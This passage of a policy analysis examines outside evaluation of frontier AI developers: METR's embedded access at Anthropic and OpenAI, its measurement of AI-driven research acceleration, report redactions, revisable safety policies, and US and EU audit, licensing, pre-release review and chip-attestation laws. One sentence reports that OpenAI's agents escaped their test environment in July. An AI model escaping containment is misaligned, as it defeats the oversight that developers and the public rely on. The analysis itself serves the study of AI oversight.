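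OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said that evaluators can ask to talk to employees who are not on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as deep and said it covered the tools and models most important for assessing safety claims.

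The access may be deep enough for these assessments, but it falls short of what an employee ordinarily has. An employee can ask a colleague a question without the company's permission and can come across a problem that nobody had agreed to investigate. Anthropic's terms for METR come closer to employee access, even though they exclude the architecture. OpenAI could still meet the pledge in a later phase.

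The critics included three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation and whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. According to Mowshowitz, the ostensible reason for the dismissals was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. The researchers say the new structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants, and they regard it as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, writes that during his last week he watched auditors negotiate over small improvements in access, and that when he asked colleagues why this was necessary after a public commitment, nobody had a good answer.

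Mowshowitz does not claim to know whether the dismissals were justified, but he expects them to discourage others from talking to evaluators. That seems plausible even if OpenAI had good grounds, because employees cannot easily tell how much they can safely share. Written protection for staff who answer an evaluator's questions would help more than a general promise of access.

### METR's measurement of acceleration at Anthropic

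METR's 5 November report on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is the most detailed public example of outsiders working with a developer's internal data. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says this work began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it.

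METR carried out the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and forecasts for future models. METR also held about 15 interviews with important staff, under an agreement that excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it judged too sensitive to share. Mowshowitz quotes METR's account of this access.

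METR's central estimate is that progress in October 2026 was twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. The main published evidence is a capability index that Anthropic calculates from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR gave a wider range, about 1.3 to 3, because the index might be misleading. It covers tasks that are easy to check, and earlier progress may have been unusually slow, both of which could exaggerate the acceleration.

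Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher than the acceleration of 1.7 times Anthropic had previously reported because METR included newer, unreleased models that outsiders could not test. Two of these models finished training during METR's assessment, one in August or September and the other in September or October, according to the training dates in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. An assessment limited to models available at the start would have been out of date before METR published it.

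METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty. By a simple calculation, the pace without the other causes would be about 1.7 times the old pace. A rule that counted only AI's contribution could therefore produce a different result from one that counted the whole acceleration.

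METR also saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion, having changed its understanding of the possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. The full report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

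McCandlish gave two reasons for the redactions. The details of what drove the acceleration were commercially sensitive, and publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but thought Anthropic had made the right choice. The second reason has some force, because an assessment meant to reduce a danger should not spread it. But it also coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge.

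Readers can check some of METR's conclusions much better than others. The index scores behind the estimate of 1.9 are public, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks and its reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI. Redactions need not be this extensive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, METR had no additional redacted information important to its conclusions.

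Outsiders can test redacted claims indirectly. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of progress. Progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. If researchers' labour and the compute for their experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because good ideas become harder to find.

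In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that its latest model made them about 12 times as productive. This is close to the initial speedup that Cotra's result requires, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and individual productivity differs from the company's. Cotra's result also depends on her assumptions. If labour mattered twice as much as experimental compute in her formula, the required initial speedup would be only about three to five times. The comparison shows that the claims are compatible, but it does not make up for the missing evidence.

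A gate may not need a public report if whoever acts on the attestation can examine the evidence. A regulator, for example, could read the full 100 pages in confidence. Here, nobody outside the arrangement had to approve anything, so most people had only the redacted version.

### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. It applies when Anthropic observes or expects two years' worth of progress at the baseline pace in a single year. The baseline takes into account the fastest extended progress made without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out this wording and tracks Anthropic's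 statements about it.

In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR, which also read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in that version. The public wording was literally accurate, but it would have been equally accurate if the factor had been 1.3. METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration.

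| Date in 2026 | Whose view | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November | Anthropic, in an amended share prospectus | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | It is plausible that Anthropic had crossed it by 15 July |
| 6 November | Cotra | Anthropic appears to have crossed it already |
| 9 November | Anthropic, on its model Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, though the assessment is uncertain |
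| 10 November | Anthropic, in a second amendment | It has met the threshold, based on expected future progress |

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It added that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was writing personally. She had not taken part in the assessment or seen the unredacted report, so she based her view on the public evidence. METR had made no formal finding that the threshold was crossed.

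METR could measure the acceleration and publish its opinion, but only Anthropic could make the determination under its own policy. METR had measured past progress, while Anthropic based its November determination on what it expected from future models. The policy reasonably allows this, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it has taken place. But the relevant forecasts were among the material that Anthropic would not let METR publish, so readers had little basis for checking the determination.

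It is unclear whether METR's report influenced Anthropic's determination five days later. Anthropic had already warned that it might soon meet the threshold, and McCandlish had promised a separate company analysis. Zinner found the determination in the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale and found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom. That setting may also have mattered, because a company that misleads investors can face legal claims and so has a reason to be candid whether or not evaluators are involved.

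Crossing the threshold met the condition of a conditional rule, but it did not stop any training, and the action that followed was mostly a list of plans. Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications and that more reports would follow. Its policy includes plans to record AI development more closely, do more ambitious security research and test alignment systematically. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

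### Developers can rewrite their own gates

Anthropic's policy originally committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped this commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses.

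Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* also quotes Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, who told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is a serious argument against one company pausing alone, and also against relying on a voluntary gate, because competition is strongest when a company would lose the most by pausing.

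The new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promises public risk reports every three to six months and a roadmap of planned safety measures. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that Anthropic can change it at any time, and concludes that the policy is a plan and that everything depends on trust in the company. Anthropic did change it again, and the version METR and Cotra used took effect in July, a month before METR's assessment began. As with Polymarket's clarifications, an attestation has to name the version it was written for, and here that version should also stay in force until the gate has acted.

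The revised policy treats comprehensive outside review of the risk reports as a goal. Such review can still improve what a company publishes. After METR reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February report, it updated the review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. It published both versions in May, with an appendix on the differences, and said it would update the review again if the final text departed from those changes in a way that affected its opinion. Readers can therefore see what changed, which they could not do if a developer revised its report privately.

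OpenAI's approach relies on safety cases, which are documented, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI says the outside assessments of models during training and internal use will complement these. A safety case can serve as a gate only if someone other than its writer can reject it. Transluce will receive safety case documentation and may find weaknesses in it, but the terms do not let it reject a case. If OpenAI made continued training conditional on a safety case, it could still decide whether its own argument was good enough, or lower the standard.

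### Funding, capacity and the power to stop

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, its money comes from private donors, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. This avoids the direct dependence on client fees that distorted the audits in Gujarat. However, AI companies give METR access and tokens, in effect free use of their models, which it needs for its evaluations and research. A developer could therefore pressure METR by offering more access or threatening to withdraw it.

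Other evaluators have closer commercial ties to AI companies or could acquire them. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Anthropic is working on an arrangement with Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an independent evaluator can't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Faculty might meet these criteria if it is well separated from the rest of Accenture, but a relying party would need to know the details of that separation before accepting Faculty's signature.

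The same few organisations also do much of the work. METR has six people inside Anthropic, has just completed the acceleration assessment there and is starting on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Keeping its teams apart protects each company's secrets, but a flaw in METR's methods could affect its findings at both. Companies can make the shortage of evaluators worse by taking up their time with negotiations over access. NPR describes the balance of power between evaluators and AI companies as lopsided, and evaluators have no uniform rules to invoke.

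No outside evaluator is known to hold a binding veto over a frontier developer's training or releases. The public terms for evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI cover access and publication, and neither company is known to require an evaluator's sign-off to proceed. Under Anthropic's February policy, the power to block major advances in capability lay with its chief science officer, chief executive, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the board's members.

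*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI development, but lists them as separate principles. An evaluator could report that a developer had exceeded a speed limit without having the authority to enforce it. METR's access would become a gate like condition (b) only if Anthropic gave up the power to proceed without METR's signature, or a law took that power away.

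## What laws and bills require of attesters

No AI company has given an outside evaluator a veto, but a legislature could do so by forbidding a developer to proceed without the evaluator's signature. At the start of December 2026, no law in force in the United States or the European Union did this for frontier models, and most of the measures that could stop a model were still bills. Developers must publish and report a good deal of information, and from 2028 an Illinois law will require large developers to hire an auditor.

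### Laws in force

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. In the framework, the developer describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The developer is therefore its own attester, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California does not require an independent audit.

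In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice for these models. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test models with systemic risk, but the developers choose the evaluators. They may skip this step if a model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. A developer that found nobody can still release the model if it judges the risk acceptable after allowing for the extra uncertainty.

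The developer sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model around the time of release and can launch without waiting for approval. After launch, the Commission can demand documents, test the model or appoint experts to do so, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, though published weights cannot be retrieved. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

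### Enacted laws that apply later

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, does not require independent audits either. Illinois will be the first state to require them, under SB 315. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a large developer must retain an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

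The Illinois Senate's version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The developer picks and pays the auditor, and no official has to approve the choice. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer can hire a more lenient auditor the following year, which gives auditors an incentive to be lenient that Gujarat's reformed audits removed.

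The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law, which includes following its own framework. Suppose the developer's framework commits it to pausing training if a model's time horizon passes 40 hours. When a model comes close, the developer can raise the limit to 80 hours and publish a justification within 30 days. The auditor could then truthfully report that the developer had complied.

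The signed report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. These officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may keep its redactions as long as it describes and justifies them. If a developer cut as much as Anthropic did from METR's acceleration report, the officials would have little more information than the public.

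An unfavourable audit does not stop any training or release. A developer breaks the law if it skips the audit or misstates its compliance. The X Radio reports that only the attorney general can enforce the penalties of up to $3 million per violation, and that the law gives private citizens no right to sue. Employees provide another check, since they may know of a problem that the audit missed. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, large developers must run an anonymous reporting process, give monthly updates to any employee who makes a report, and send quarterly summaries to officers and directors.

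California, by contrast, is regulating evaluators before requiring anybody to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations". It will designate organisations with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. They may charge market rates, but not fees that depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending them that take into account false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Each organisation must report its methods and any relevant changes in its funding every year, but the report need not include findings about any model.

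The law explicitly does not make an audit a condition of developing or deploying AI. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes an earlier version that gave the attester much more influence by granting civil immunity for harm from a model that a designated private body had certified. If that body had wrongly certified a model, victims would have lost their right to compensation, whereas under the final law they can still argue that the audit was wrong.

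Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. According to CIO Dive, it creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. A registry helps a relying party check who signed a statement, but it does not give anyone a reason to ask for one.

### Audits and licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would introduce audits at the federal level. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July 2026. Unless Congress passes it first, it will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The provisions below are from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a text dated the day before the bill was introduced.

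A developer's duties depend on its size:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it before or at deployment.
- A large developer must also have an annual audit of whether it follows its own framework, much as in Illinois. This group includes companies with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over 36 months.
- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, must also retain an independent verification organisation, or IVO. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these organisations.

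An IVO has a harder job than a compliance auditor because it judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. Under the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings benefits of $5 billion a year. An IVO that puts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 0.1% would calculate an expected loss of $1 billion and find the model acceptable, while one that puts the chance at 1% would calculate a loss of $10 billion and find it unacceptable. No current test can reliably distinguish between these two probabilities, so the choice of IVO could decide the outcome.

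The bill has better rules for reporting than for choosing the attester. Each assessment goes to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot withhold a bad one. The IVO reports at least every six months and must describe any limits on its access. After each report, the developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about the recommendations, and the IVO has another seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the plan is adequate. If the IVO concludes that new information invalidates an earlier finding, it must report this within seven days. Government officials can see the unredacted report, unlike their counterparts in Illinois.

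The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. This could serve the same purpose as the repeat readings in Gujarat, but the bill does not require it routinely. Developers would choose their own licensed IVO, and no common fund would pay for its work.

The duty to hire an IVO begins only after the government has licensed one that has room for a client, and developers then have a year to comply. If no applicant qualified, the duty would never begin. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules but no deadline for granting a licence. Suppose Congress passed the bill on 1 July 2027 and the government granted the first licence a year later. A developer could wait until July 2029 to hire an IVO, whose first report might not arrive until January 2030.

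### What happens to a negligent or dishonest verifier

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO loses its independence, uses obsolete methods or departs from its approved plan in a way that seriously impairs its work. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if a model that the IVO verified turns out to fall short of the standard, unless the IVO shows that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had not carried it out.

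This defence encourages IVOs to report problems, but also to report too many, because listing every conceivable weakness protects an IVO's licence, whereas giving a clear pass puts it at risk. Sun and colleagues warned of the same incentive in schemes that punish only false passes. Long lists of minor weaknesses would make the serious ones harder to find.

Victims could rarely recover anything from an IVO. The bill makes licensed IVOs immune from claims over catastrophic harm from the models they assess, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove with clear and convincing evidence. If an IVO took a bribe to pass a model, and the model then carried out a cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of property but injured nobody, the owners could not sue the IVO. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting facts, but its fines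 for breaches of the verification rules apply only to developers. Prosecutors might still use the general federal law against false statements to the government.

The immunity makes practical sense because a nonprofit evaluator could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and few would apply for a licence that made them liable for one. But under the bill as written, a bribed IVO risks little more than its licence and reputation. The bill could make IVOs liable for deliberate lies that cause only financial damage and still protect them for honest mistakes.

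### Emergency orders

An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use, but the referral does not bind the Secretary.

A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the risk is too urgent. The developer has ten days from receiving the order to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. If the developer asks on day 10 and the Secretary decides on day 40, five days remain to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. The Secretary cannot issue another provisional order for the same activity unless the facts are materially different. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding of imminent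 risk. The developer can resume the activity if the government lets an order lapse.

An order may depend on "the presence or absence of specified facts", such as particular safeguards. The Secretary could therefore write a conditional rule like the example in the first section, suspending a training run until a named IVO signed a statement that the latest checkpoint was below a capability threshold. The order must state the criteria for lifting the restriction, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them. However, the Secretary could issue such an order only after finding, at least provisionally, that a catastrophe was imminent, while the example rule is meant to apply well before that point.

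The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to this section of the bill. A law creating a separate system of reviews before release might therefore need to include such a reference.

The bill's effect on state law is the part most likely to change. One clause would stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. Because the clause has no delayed start, if Congress passed the bill on 1 July 2027, it would presumably block the Illinois audits due in January 2028, but the federal compliance audits would not be compulsory until July 2028.

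Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking the bill and may proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only weaker state laws. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain because a Republican remains in the White House.

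### Government review before release

The clearest proposal for a gate on release is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes its main terms. Before first releasing a covered model, or deploying one after substantial changes, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Release would generally depend on the developer carrying out the NSA's recommendations.

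Thirty days include about 21 working days, just over the 20 that the AEF-1 standard gives as a common minimum for an independent evaluation. The limit is therefore reasonable for one model at a time. But if the government misses its deadline, the developer may release the model. Suppose the NSA can review two models at once, each review takes 40 days, and five developers submit models on the same day. The first two reviews finish in time. The next two would finish on day 80 and the last on day 120, but those three developers can release their models on day 60 without a completed review.

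This default would be safer if it did not apply to published weights, or if the deadline moved when several models arrived together. The gate also covers only deployment, so it would not apply to a model that escaped from its test environment before release, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The FRONTIER Act's assessments and emergency orders do cover internal use.

According to MeriTalk, President Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to develop a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. An agency that discovered a dangerous capability could warn the developer but could not use this framework to stop the release.

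The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September, is also voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A signatory would not break the law by ignoring its auditor.

A 2025 U.S. Senate bill, S. 2938, would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. It would ban anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without meeting the bill's duties, which include handing over details of training and architecture, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. This bill too would make deployment conditional, but on the developer cooperating with the programme rather than on getting a good result.

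### Conditions on the supply of chips

Export controls already make the supply of AI chips conditional, because sellers need a licence to send advanced chips to certain buyers. The weak point is officials' knowledge of the buyer. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, although none had shipped by then. A *New York Times* investigation found that some approved companies had ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military. Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and large Nvidia customer, was accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China. The Commerce Department added it to a list of restricted companies on 23 November.

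A chip that attests to its own location could expose some diversion of this kind. In one common proposal, a server in a known place sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 4 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A chip in Hong Kong could not answer a server in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometres away, in less than 17 milliseconds. A slow reply proves little about where the chip is, because a busy network can delay it. Somebody who had extracted the chip's signing key could also answer from another machine.

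The Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447), as introduced in 2025, would require export-controlled AI chips to have a mechanism for verifying their location. Chips that could not attest to their location in this way could not be exported. Sellers would also have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had been diverted. In November 2026, lawmakers circulated revised provisions from this and other chip bills for the annual defence bill. The Republican speaker of the House and the House Democratic leader both supported adding chip restrictions, but the defence bill's final contents were still undecided at the start of December.

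Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia has announced it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips. This requirement applies sooner than any new law could, but the attester is the customer whose conduct is in question. Nvidia, the relying party, also loses business if it cuts off a customer after a bad report. A regulator that received the chips' signed replies directly would not have to rely on the customer's word, and would not lose business by acting on a bad report.

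A chip's location also does not reveal who is using it. A Chinese developer can rent a chip in Malaysia, and every location check will correctly place the chip there. Commerce issued an interim rule on 16 November to address such rentals, and a revised version of another bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would ban remote access from China to the most advanced chips. Enforcing either measure requires an attestation about the customer, which cloud providers are better placed to supply than the chip is.

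### Which rules can stop a developer

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Attester | After an unfavourable report | If no report arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, under a law in force | External evaluator | The Commission may restrict the model | Release can proceed if nobody qualified is available |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits from 2028 | Auditor | Publication | Possible fine |
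| California SB 813 | Enacted; criteria due by 2028 | Designated organisation | Possible use in court | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Licensed IVO | Possible emergency order | Possible fine |
| American AI Security Act | Bill | NSA | Release generally waits for changes | Release can proceed |
| June executive order | Voluntary | Federal agencies | No legal bar to release | No legal bar to release |
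| White House Accord | Voluntary | External auditor | No legal effect | No legal effect |
| Chip Security Act | Bill | Chip | Seller reports known diversion | No export if the chip lacks the mechanism |

Of the laws and bills on AI models, only the American AI Security Act would make release depend on what an attester found. The one strict condition in the Illinois measure and the FRONTIER Act is that a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement would help officials find the company by listing details such as its name, address, owners and contacts, but it has no bearing on whether the model is safe.

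A fine can work like a gate if it costs the developer more than the violation is worth. Suppose again that an early release is worth $100 million to a developer. The largest Illinois penalty for one violation would equal 3% of that. Under the FRONTIER Act, the fine of $1 million a day for breaking the audit rules would cancel the gain after 100 days, and the fine of $10 million a day for defying an emergency order would cancel it after ten. The European maximum for a company with $20 billion in annual turnover is $600 million, which is enough to deter the violation if the company expects the Commission to detect and punish it.

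### Objections to audits and licences

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", and cites the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). The Gujarat trial supports her argument, since honest reports changed the plants' behaviour mainly where a severe penalty was likely.

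Supporters of the FRONTIER Act can reply that it requires more than testing. The developer must answer each recommendation, and the government receives the IVO's opinion of that answer and may issue an emergency order if the danger is imminent. For less urgent problems, the bill does not directly fine a developer that answers on time but refuses to make the changes. However, it requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and Bogen's objection would be much weaker if those rules were strict. The objection applies fully to Illinois, where the developer can decline the improvements an auditor recommends.

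Bogen also co-wrote a paper in September that warns of capture and "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from new competitors. The bill's sponsors reply that it covers only a handful of companies. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin as saying that it leaves out start-ups. The thresholds support his claim, because a company that has spent less than $1 billion on AI development in three years needs neither an auditor nor an IVO. OpenAI supports the audit requirement, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI would itself bear the heaviest duties, which makes it less likely that it supports the requirement to burden its rivals.

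The thresholds are high, and the Under Secretary may raise them but not lower them, so a developer that found a much cheaper way to build a dangerous model could stay outside the audit rules permanently. The thresholds also do not prevent capture of the auditors. An IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on the market for IVOs and on threats to their independence. These measures would probably expose an IVO that owned shares in its client, but they would be less effective against one that was lenient because it had only three possible clients and wanted to keep them. Assigning licensed IVOs to developers at random would address this leniency more directly, and the licensing system would provide the list to draw from.

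Gottheimer objects that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. The objection is strong for tests of biological weapons and cyberattack risks, where the evaluator may need classified knowledge to recognise what is dangerous. It matters less for judging whether a developer's monitoring works or whether its framework is adequate. The government could also give some private evaluators clearances. The FRONTIER Act lets an IVO hire specialists for part of an assessment while remaining responsible for all of it.

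Clearances would not solve the capacity problem, which affects the NSA as well. If the agency were too overloaded to review a model by the deadline, Gottheimer's bill would let the model be released unreviewed. More reviews would finish on time if the NSA examined only the capabilities that require classified knowledge and private evaluators did the rest. The law would then have to specify whether a release needed both signatures and what would happen if only one arrived.
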